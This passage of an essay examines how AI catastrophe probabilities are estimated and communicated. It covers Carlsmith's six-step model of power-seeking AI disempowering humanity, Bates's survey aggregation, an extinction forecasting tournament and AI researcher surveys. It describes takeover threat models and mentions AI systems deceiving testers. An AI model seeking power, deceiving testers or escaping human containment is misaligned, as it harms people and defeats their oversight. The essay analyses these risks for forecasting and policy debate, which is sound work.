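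Surveys record people's quick impressions, and working analysts may do better. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts had been too cautious. Friedman suggests that review inside the organisation may reduce individual overconfidence and even overcorrect it. Unlike the surveyed officials, the tournament forecasters whose accuracy suffered when Friedman and colleagues rounded their percentages had seen how their earlier forecasts turned out. The officials' results apply best to people who are new to giving probabilities and never learn how accurate they were, which probably describes many people who are asked for a probability about AI.

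### Extra digits as a sign of confidence

Critics also see false precision in numbers with too many digits, such as GiveWell's corrected figure of $326.43 per DALY for deworming. This objection has more support than their objection to using numbers instead of words.

Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) showed people answers to factual questions, some exact, such as 2,611 miles, and others round, such as 2,600 miles. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, participants judged that the people who gave exact answers were more confident. The researchers then paid 163 people to guess the prices of goods with help from an imaginary audience, some of whom suggested round prices such as $60 and others exact ones such as $63. When participants chose advisers for later rounds, they preferred the audience members who had suggested exact prices. The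 Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* points out that a charlatan could exploit this, since the participants were responding to apparent confidence and had no evidence of expertise.

*How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020) later found a similar but modest effect in a preregistered experiment with 195 people. They gave more weight to more precise advice, though not reliably at every step, and there was no point at which extra precision made them follow it less. Experts may be less easily swayed, since *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) found that very precise opening figures can backfire with them.

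Treating precision as a sign of accuracy is partly sensible. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that, among estimates people made under uncertainty, those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate. The number of figures helped predict accuracy even after the researchers accounted for the estimators' own confidence ratings. People round when they are unsure, and listeners have learned to expect it.

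A spreadsheet prints $326.43 whether its inputs are measurements or guesses, so the cents don't indicate how far to trust the result. In three experiments, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) found that a precise figure, such as $29.75 instead of $30, pulled people's later estimates towards it more strongly, but only when it came from a person who could be expected to communicate cooperatively. Precision made no difference when participants believed that an automatic procedure had produced the figure. By that reasoning, readers who know that a model printed the cents may ignore them. False precision is a greater danger when a charity's director or an AI researcher repeats the model's output in a speech, because listeners will take the digits as a sign of what the speaker knows.

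Decimals can also lower trust. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using a website that estimated their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The website randomly gave each person either 2% or a nearby figure with up to three decimal places, such as 2.1%, 2.13% or 2.133%. People believed the whole number slightly more than the others, and 7% to 10% more of them rated it highly believable. Those who saw decimals were also less likely to remember the risk, even roughly, at the end of the survey. The effect on belief was the opposite of what critics of false precision predict, though it was tiny, with the number of decimals accounting for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings.

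*Psychological AI* describes another experiment, in which rounding helped memory. Some people read that the University of California had offered places to 28,752 of 41,282 transfer applicants, and others read 30,000 of 40,000. Those who read the rounded figures recalled numbers closer to the exact ones, which they had never seen. When readers have to remember a figure, an exact number can leave them less well informed than a round one.

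These experiments gave people different tasks. People choosing between two unknown advisers have little to judge them by except how each one talks, while people reading about their own cancer risk have only one figure and nothing to compare it with. Charity evaluation and AI forecasting are often more like the first task, because donors and journalists choose whom to listen to long before anyone can check the answers.

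A confident manner has a similar effect. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* reports three experiments in which college students compared two invented financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer the adviser who gave overconfident, extreme probabilities to the one who was reasonably well calibrated. But *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to see high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seemed to justify it. The preference also reverses once people learn how accurate the speakers were, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

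### Whether a range costs trust

Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty does little damage to trust, although if people reward confidence, an honest forecaster who says "between 5% and 30%" might lose the audience to one who says 17%. In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) told some readers that figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming were uncertain. Trust fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

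Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people act on a numerical forecast that comes with a range. In 12 experiments, 17,615 participants with money at stake chose between their own forecast and an adviser's, which was shown either alone or with a confidence interval. In all but one experiment, participants were at least somewhat more likely to follow the adviser when the forecast included an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. An evaluator that publishes a range therefore has little reason to fear that donors will disregard its estimate.

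If a range makes advice more persuasive, a range that is too narrow will mislead people more than a bare number would. The two published intervals for malaria deaths, for example, both looked careful, but they did not overlap.

Readers seem to give forecasters more credit for numbers of either kind than for words. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, replicated earlier findings that forecasters who give an event a low probability lose less credibility when it happens if they used a number instead of a phrase. The experiments support the National Intelligence Council's worry that percentages would suggest too much rigour only in that readers think better of someone who gives a number. The officials in the hostage scenario did not become more willing to act on one. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets out a principle from the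 psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten that a statement should be only as precise as the uncertainty allows. Following this principle would limit the problem. A forecaster with little evidence could still use numbers, but should give a range such as 60% to 80%.

### From surveys to decisions

Almost all of this evidence comes from questionnaires that measured stated support, trust, memory or accuracy. Hardly any studies followed a real choice to see whether it turned out better.

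In 2011 President Obama was given conflicting percentages when he had to decide whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be hiding. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and other accounts say he treated it as a coin toss. On the official scale those estimates are "likely" and "unlikely", which sound contradictory, but the percentages make it clear that the two sides were 20 points apart and both far from sure. Obama ordered the raid and bin Laden was there but, as with the Bay of Pigs, one outcome can't settle whether using numbers instead of words mattered.

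Friedman proposes war games as a middle course. Players put in more effort than people filling in a survey, and organisers can watch how players use the estimates they receive. He warns that a game would have to include a very large number of probability judgements for their accuracy to be measurable. He also warns that it would be hard to vary one thing, such as whether people work alone or in groups, while keeping everything else the same.

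## Estimating AI catastrophe by multiplying the steps towards it

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people estimate the probability of one either by naming a figure outright or by splitting the event into steps, guessing the chance of each step and multiplying. The second method resembles a cost-effectiveness model, and critics think people who learned to rank charities by multiplying guesses have carried the habit over to AI, where the guesses are worse and the stakes much larger.

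Cosmos Institute traces how this approach was inherited through expected value, which effective altruists use to choose between causes. Open Philanthropy used subjective probabilities to weigh AI risk against global health, biosecurity and farm animal welfare. Effective altruists have directed hundreds of millions of dollars to reducing the risk of AI catastrophe.

The essay also criticizes how people defend their numbers. Someone challenged on a p(doom) of 15% can call it a rough heuristic, but then put the same 15% into an expected value calculation when there is money to allocate. Cosmos Institute says people should either stop making the calculation or hold the number to the standard of a serious input. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think such figures are too unreliable to guide policy.

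Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how people come to hold these beliefs. They describe a community united by effective altruism and concern about existential risk, which recruits members and produces knowledge through web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. The recruitment and the knowledge production reinforce each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, these researchers may have left behind some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

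If that description is right, fifty estimates from this community are weaker evidence than fifty from people who had never read each other's work. But to judge whether a number is too high or too low, or how precise it is, we have to look at a worked estimate rather than the history of the belief.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The usual example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which estimates the probability that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy with guidance from Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who had defended DCP2's cost-effectiveness estimates ten years earlier, so the two fields share people.

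Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. Power helps with almost any goal, so he thought such systems might seek it even if nobody asked them to. He used "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control.

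Each probability in his argument is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The table gives his figures and shows how their product changes if each moves by ten percentage points.

| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
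| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth deploying | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

He gave reasons for each figure. His 20% doubt about incentives, for example, came mostly from the possibility that collections of narrow systems could do the work without any of them planning. He put the fifth step at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humans losing control. But these reasons don't explain why he chose 40% rather than 30% or 50%.

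A ten-point disagreement about any one step is small, but the last column is nearly eight times the one before it. A ten-point change matters most at the steps with low probabilities. Raising a step from 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth. All six guesses are also quite likely to err in the same direction, because someone who is gloomy about AI in general will tend to be gloomy at every step.

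When Carlsmith put in low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He rounded the product to 5% and added that he would probably raise it by a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe outside the six steps, though he said such differences were "in the noise anyway".

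In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The report still gives only the six probabilities behind the original 5%, so readers can't inspect the guesses behind the new figure. Raising each original probability by ten points or less would double the product. For example, 74%, 90%, 45%, 74%, 45% and 100% multiply to about 10%.

### How far the likeness to charity evaluation goes

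Both kinds of estimate start from guesses, but Carlsmith's relies on them more. GiveWell's model of deworming begins with an effect measured in a trial, however much GiveWell then reduces it by judgement. Carlsmith's model has no measured inputs, so the critics' comparison, if anything, makes the AI estimate seem better grounded than it is.

Errors compound when uncertain numbers are multiplied, both in estimates of AI catastrophe and in DCP2's estimate for deworming. The deworming estimate was wrong by a factor of 96, and it could have been wrong by a factor of 1,000. But a probability can't exceed 100%, so an estimate of 5% can be too low by a factor of 20 at most, though it can be too high by any factor.

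Estimates of AI risk are much harder to check. Somebody still had the table behind DCP2's count of impaired children, so GiveWell could show that the count was wrong, but no table could show that Carlsmith's 40% should have been 20%. Cosmos Institute distinguishes between proximate and ultimate estimates. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospital admissions were a proximate estimate and the share of infected people who would die was the ultimate one. Epidemiologists had models connecting the two that they could test against actual deaths. Researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives its testers in a laboratory, but no tested model connects that measurement to a probability of extinction.

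Carlsmith's steps narrow the gap a little. He chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted, and people would notice a trillion dollars of damage. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises as narrower claims, such as that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, so that evidence can bear on each one separately. A bare p(doom) does not allow this. Confirmation of the last two steps, however, would come too late to act on.

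Charity evaluators can also use similar programmes to judge how much to trust an estimate, but an AI catastrophe would have no precedent. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that the probability of such an event depends on a person's framework, the set of concepts that makes some explanations simple to express and others complicated. In Yudkowsky's framework, catastrophe through misaligned AI is the simple default. In a different framework it needs a long explanation, and the essay holds that the evidence now coming in can't show which framework is right. The argument goes too far as a general rule, because astronomers on a planet that had never been hit by an asteroid could still use physics to work out what a large one would do. But it is stronger for AI, because researchers have no comparably tested theory of how advanced AI systems will behave.

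The comparison with GiveWell is weakest on ranking. GiveWell compares programmes, but Carlsmith said explicitly that he was not discussing what could be done about the risk or how such work compared with work on other problems. Funders who want to make that comparison between problems also need an estimate of how much a given sum of money would reduce the risk.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and a $1 billion programme would reduce the risk by a thousandth of its value. At a risk of 5%, the programme would save 400,000 lives in expectation, at $2,500 each. At 1.6% the cost would be about $7,800 per life, and at 12.7% about $1,000. A funder who could otherwise save a life for $5,000 would support the programme on Carlsmith's original figures but reject it if every step were ten points lower. If the programme reduced the risk by only one part in 100,000,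 saving a life would cost $250,000 at a risk of 5%. Nobody has measured that reduction either, and its plausible range could easily be much wider than the range for the risk.

The charge that people switch between calling a number rough and using it is fair against anyone who admits to a range of 1% to 40% and then multiplies by 5% alone. A funder can legitimately use a rough number if they run the calculation over the whole range and say whether the answer changes. Carlsmith didn't multiply by one number while admitting to a wide range. His report asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly" and said his main point didn't depend on them. Cosmos Institute accuses funders in general terms and doesn't identify a grant decision that a different probability would have reversed.

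### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is very likely, has the opposite complaint, that multiplying the steps makes the risk look too small. He calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the same objection when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. Yudkowsky's standard example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican nominee, reasoning that Trump had to survive six stages with roughly even odds at each. But a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than one who has survived none, so his odds at the fifth should be better than even. Trump won the nomination, although that alone doesn't prove Silver wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

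People find it hard to adjust the probability of a later step for the earlier ones, even when a question tells them to assume the earlier ones have happened. For example, three steps might all depend on how difficult it is to control AI. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if control is difficult and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers the two cases equally likely will give each step 50% on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5%. Once the first step has happened, control is probably difficult, so the second step has an 82% chance. If that happens too, the third has an 89% chance.

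Reluctance to give high probabilities has a similar effect. If someone never goes above 80%, the product can't exceed about 26% for six steps, 11% for ten or 1% for twenty, whatever the steps are. Somebody who knew nothing and picked six numbers at random between 10% and 90% would get a product of 1.6% on average.

The estimate also depends on whether the listed steps lead to catastrophe or to survival. Suppose a person gives 65% to each of six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to occur. Multiplying these gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe. If an interviewer instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and the person again says 65% for each, the chance of survival is about 8% and the chance of catastrophe is about 92%. The two sets of answers contradict each other, but a person who sees only one list won't notice.

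Multiplying the steps also leaves out every route that skips one, which is why Carlsmith called his estimate a lower bound. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or a system that doesn't plan in his sense might seek power anyway. One further route with an independent 5% chance would bring his total to nearly 10%. He added a percentage point or two for the missing routes, which assumes that they are minor, and called this adjustment "especially unprincipled".

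He had anticipated most of this. He pointed out that some events do require many things to happen, and that asking directly for the probability of a catastrophe can hide how many. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded it in terms of avoiding catastrophe and got about 95%. He acknowledged that these checks are weak, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep all the versions consistent. Someone who saw only the three-step version might have given quite different answers.

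Dropping the steps would make it harder to say where people disagree. Someone who thinks 5% is too high can point to the step they think Carlsmith got wrong, so that others can debate it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, accuses them of using theories that nothing could refute to hide a lack of evidence. Whether or not that is fair, the multiple-stage objection is a reason to distrust a low product but not evidence for a high probability.

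### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist who was one of the people who had urged GiveWell to analyse the uncertainty in its models, argued that the usual estimates were too high. Analysts in his field routinely vary all their inputs. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, he searched effective altruist and AI safety forums for models that gave a probability to each step towards AI catastrophe. He found eleven, but ten were reviews that put different numbers into Carlsmith's model.

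Bates wrote his essay for a competition run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It said an estimate of 3% would make it rethink its strategy. The essay therefore came out of the forums, forecasts and prizes that Ahmed and colleagues describe, although this prize was for challenging the community's view.

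Of the 42 people who answered his survey on those forums, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. He took AGI as given, which removed Carlsmith's first step, and he added a step for the chance that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens when reasonable guesses imply there should be many. For each of the six questions, he picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. He did this 5,000 times and treated each product as the level of risk in a world that might be ours. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. He gave the overall average as 1.6% and concluded that the real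 risk was almost ten times lower than most experts thought.

The spread is lopsided because one low answer can sharply reduce the product, and a high answer can't make up for it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged.

The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes instead from the kind of average Bates used. He converted each probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), took the geometric mean of the odds and converted the result back into a probability. This gives more weight to answers close to 0% or 100% than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, while Bates's method gives 9%. For 99% and 50%, the ordinary average is 74.5% and his method gives 91%. The method therefore raised the averages for single steps, many of which drew answers near 100%,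 and lowered the averages for the products, many of which were near zero.

The table shows the results of combining the same 42 people's answers in different ways. Bates calculated some of these results after readers questioned his method.

| Way of combining the answers | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|
| Average the direct estimates of the overall risk | 23.2% | – |
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.7% |
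| Multiply each person's own steps, then average | 2.3% | – |
| Mix different people's answers at random, multiply, then average | 1.6% | 9.7% |

With ordinary averages, mixing the answers at random makes no difference, because when numbers are drawn independently, the average of their products equals the product of their averages. Uncertainty about each step spreads out the possible risks but doesn't lower their mean. Bates was right about the spread, but his claim that experts overestimate the risk almost tenfold depends on his choice of average. The figures in the table differ by a factor of 14, so the decimal place in 1.6% is false precision, and a larger survey wouldn't have fixed it.

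The table also supports the multiple-stage objection. When Bates asked these people for the overall risk, their answers averaged 23.2%. When he multiplied each person's own steps and averaged the products in the same way, he got a tenth of that. Perhaps people forgot to assume that the earlier steps had happened when they estimated the later ones, or perhaps they ignored how many things had to happen when they estimated the overall risk. The survey can't show which, but at least one of the two sets of answers must be badly wrong.

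Bates pointed out some of the other weaknesses himself. He called his method "incredibly brittle" if answers to different steps are related. They probably are, because someone who thinks AI will be hard to control probably also thinks it will be hard to stop. Random mixing breaks that link by combining one person's optimistic answers with another's pessimistic ones. The result also depends on a few extreme answers. When he removed outlying answers, including the lowest tenth for each step, the 1.6% rose to about 7%. He also had only one structure to test, in which every step has to happen. Merging some of the steps made very low risks less common, but he didn't add any alternative routes to catastrophe.

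### The mean and the median

Bates thought the spread mattered more than the 1.6%, and that a funder should plan separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk world. Whether that is good advice depends on what the funder can find out before acting.

Suppose you believe there is a 90% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.1%. The median is 0.1%, because that figure has more than half of the probability. Bates's average is 0.2%. So you could truthfully say both that the risk is probably tiny and that it is about one in twenty.

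An insurer faces the same situation in a town where a careless electrician wired a tenth of the houses. Each of those houses has a 50% chance of burning down over ten years, and each of the others has a 0.1% chance. If the insurer covers 1,000 houses without knowing who wired them, it should expect about 51 fires, so it has to charge every owner for a 5.1% risk. If it charged for the median risk of 0.1%, it would collect only enough to pay for one fire.

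The mean is therefore the right figure for anyone who has to act without learning more. That includes a funder multiplying a risk by a number of lives, since nearly all the expected deaths come from the dangerous worlds. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds for combining several people's estimates of the same event. But a person who has spread their own belief over several possible risks would lose money betting at odds based on it. Someone who thinks an event is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance should bet as though the chance were 25%. Bates's method would give about 9%, which would lead them to turn down profitable bets.

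The spread is useful when someone can inspect the wiring. Suppose a fire costs $200,000 and rewiring a house for $8,000 removes the danger. An owner who doesn't know the condition of the wiring faces an expected loss of about $10,200, so rewiring is worthwhile. If the owner instead pays $500 for an inspection and rewires only if the wiring is bad, the expected cost falls to about $1,500, most of which comes from the inspection and the one-in-ten chance of rewiring. The mean risk is 5.1% in both cases, so an owner who looked only at the mean would pay for the rewiring without considering an inspection.

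That is the best argument for Bates's approach, so he recommended spending much more on finding out which kind of world we live in. His results suggested first studying whether people could still contain an AI system that had begun to seize power. Self-described experts put the chance of failure at 76% on average, while the whole group put it at 57%. This was the largest gap between the two on any step.

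But his survey can't show that there is anything to inspect. One respondent may answer 50% because they think the outcome depends on accidents nobody can foresee. Another may give the same answer because they think containment is either nearly impossible or nearly certain to work, and that research could settle which. Research would help only the second person, yet Bates's model treats their answers identically. The different risks in his 5,000 worlds come from differences between people, which isn't the same as uncertainty that anyone could resolve.

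A funder also needs to know in which scenarios a programme would reduce the risk. If, as before, there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, a programme that halves the risk in the safer case and does nothing in the dangerous one lowers the mean risk by 0.045 percentage points. A programme that cuts the risk from 50% to 45% in the dangerous case and does nothing in the safer one lowers the mean by 0.5 points, about eleven times as much, even though there is a 90% chance that it makes no difference.

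## Surveys and tournaments on the risk of extinction from AI

Bates relied on 42 people who answered a survey on web forums. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts, tried to get better estimates through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 superforecasters, who had good forecasting records, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants had from June to October to debate, and the institute rewarded good work.

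### How the tournament produced its numbers

Participants went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The main question on AI was how likely it was to cause human extinction, or to cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A permanent loss of control to AI that left billions of people alive would not count, so the answers should be lower than estimates like Carlsmith's 5%, which includes that outcome.

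A tournament in 2022 cannot reward forecasters for being right about 2100. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and early events that can stand in for the distant outcome are hard to find. For questions that went beyond 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters, and they scored higher the closer these predictions were. The method assumes that people who work harder at a question get closer to the truth, and that the best way to predict the forecasts of others who work hard is to do the same work.

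Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. Forecasters graded this way were as accurate as those graded against the outcomes with a conventional scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people who faced neither kind of grading. But when there is little evidence, people can also predict one another's forecasts from what they have all read. The tournament's background material on AI quoted seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%.

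The table shows the median answers for 2100. Its last row comes from a separate survey of 912 college graduates. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population. The first column for experts covers only those who specialised in AI.

| Group | Extinction from AI | Extinction from any cause | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 1% | 9% |
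| Experts | 3% | 6% | 20% |
| College graduates | 2% | 5% | – |

Estimates varied widely around each group's median. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. The superforecasters' upper quartile was 1%, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the institute's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

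The second digit in the superforecasters' median of 0.38% means very little, because the median changes with which forecasters are included. After the tournament, 78 of the superforecasters answered a further survey, and the median of their original tournament forecasts was 0.225%, about two fifths lower than the full group's. For the 21 AI experts who responded, the median was 2%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

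Respondents to that survey also gave estimates on the assumption that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Superforecasters then put the risk of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while experts put it at 6% and 7%. The ninefold gap between the groups had shrunk to little more than twofold for 2200, so much of the disagreement seems to concern how soon very capable AI will arrive and how quickly it could cause extinction. The comparison is rough because the samples were small and the survey did not define "extinction".

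The two groups came even closer to agreeing when the institute asked them how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing catastrophic risks, and of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% compared with 2.13%), perhaps because they thought work on AI had less funding. They put nuclear weapons ahead only when they divided a hypothetical $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything. It therefore hardly mattered to a donor with a modest sum to give which group's estimates were more accurate.

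### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even among the most active and despite prizes for persuading others. The organisers had hoped that experts, with their knowledge, and superforecasters, with their skill at prediction, would converge on good forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

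Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayesians should, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their existing views when there is little risk of events embarrassing them by proving them wrong. Consistent with this, participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

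Participants also offered more mundane explanations. Discussion took place in comment threads among a dozen or so mostly anonymous users. One forecaster recalled waiting more than a week for a reply, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Better conversations might have shifted people's views more, although both sides did hear the main arguments.

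The institute later brought together people with opposing views to find out why they disagreed, and traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. In the earlier tournament, the forecasters most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect much the same from the next few years, events in those years will do little to show which group is right.

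### The same question in percentages and in odds

The institute also tested how much the form of a question affects the answer. The college graduates in the table had answered in percentages. In a follow-up, they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a newborn baby becomes US president, and then gave their own estimates as "a 1-in-X chance". Their median estimate for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

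No plausible change of mind about AI explains a drop of that size. The test both changed the form of the answer and added the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Someone who believes extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 2% because it is near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 100, and 1 in 30 million because it is well past the example about the president. If so, the graduates held a vague belief and expressed it as a different number in each format.

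Katja Grace, who leads the best-known surveys of AI researchers, answered this objection in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argued that a person whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. She also argued that people with artificially high estimates should lower them as they come across other rare events, yet researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't. Both are fair points about researchers, but the simplest way to settle the matter would be to ask half of the next sample for a 1-in-X answer.

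### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. The first asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome within 100 years, and the third asked about it as a result of human inability to control AI.

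The median estimate was 5% for the first two versions of the question and 10% for the version about losing control of AI. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The 2022 survey had produced the same reversal. Mentioning a mechanism apparently made the outcome easier to imagine and doubled the median answer. Other questions were even more sensitive to wording. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the same odds to the automation of every occupation only by 2098.

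The 2024 results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median for the general version rose from 5% to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. This rise may overstate the change in concern, because researchers tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when a few people change their answers. Across all three versions, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave 10% or more. If about 15 of them had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have fallen below 10%. The spread of answers is better evidence of concern than the median. A quarter of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of 25% or more.

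Most people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't reply. In 2024 it wrote to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people (10%) responded. It kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15%. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results would overstate the field's concern.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this happened in 2023. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, which means that few people quit when they reached the questions on extinction. Some groups were less likely to reply, but this sometimes lowered the result. People who had been undergraduates in Asia, for example, were 16% less likely than average to take part and gave higher estimates of the risk. Most tellingly, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little"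 about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

That last result is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not produce the headline figure. It also makes the figure harder to treat as expert knowledge. People who had barely considered the subject gave the same number as everyone else, and the college graduates, who had no particular expertise, came close to it, so 5% may simply be what an educated person writes when asked about something alarming and obscure.

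The choice of respondents changes the estimate more than any of these adjustments. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Svenska Dagbladet*, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about a similar outcome before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one university gave 60% to 80%, others called the risk low, and others said that nobody knew enough to give an estimate. If a survey requires a percentage, people in this last group must either give a number anyway or be left out of the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may also attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about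 what the field can achieve.

Experts have given the same 10% figure for very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a panel of more than 270 experts, convened by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, who gave a 10% chance that AI would kill over a million people or cause over $100 billion in losses within five years unless developers added safeguards. The same article quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who thinks it not unreasonable to give a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade. A disaster on the panel's scale ought to be far more likely than human extinction. People may be using 10% to mean "unlikely, but take it seriously", much as intelligence analysts used "a serious possibility".

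*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and got the same answer the researchers gave. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. Developers train these models on human writing, including articles about p(doom), so the models' agreement with the researchers adds almost no independent evidence.

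### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the figures in policy

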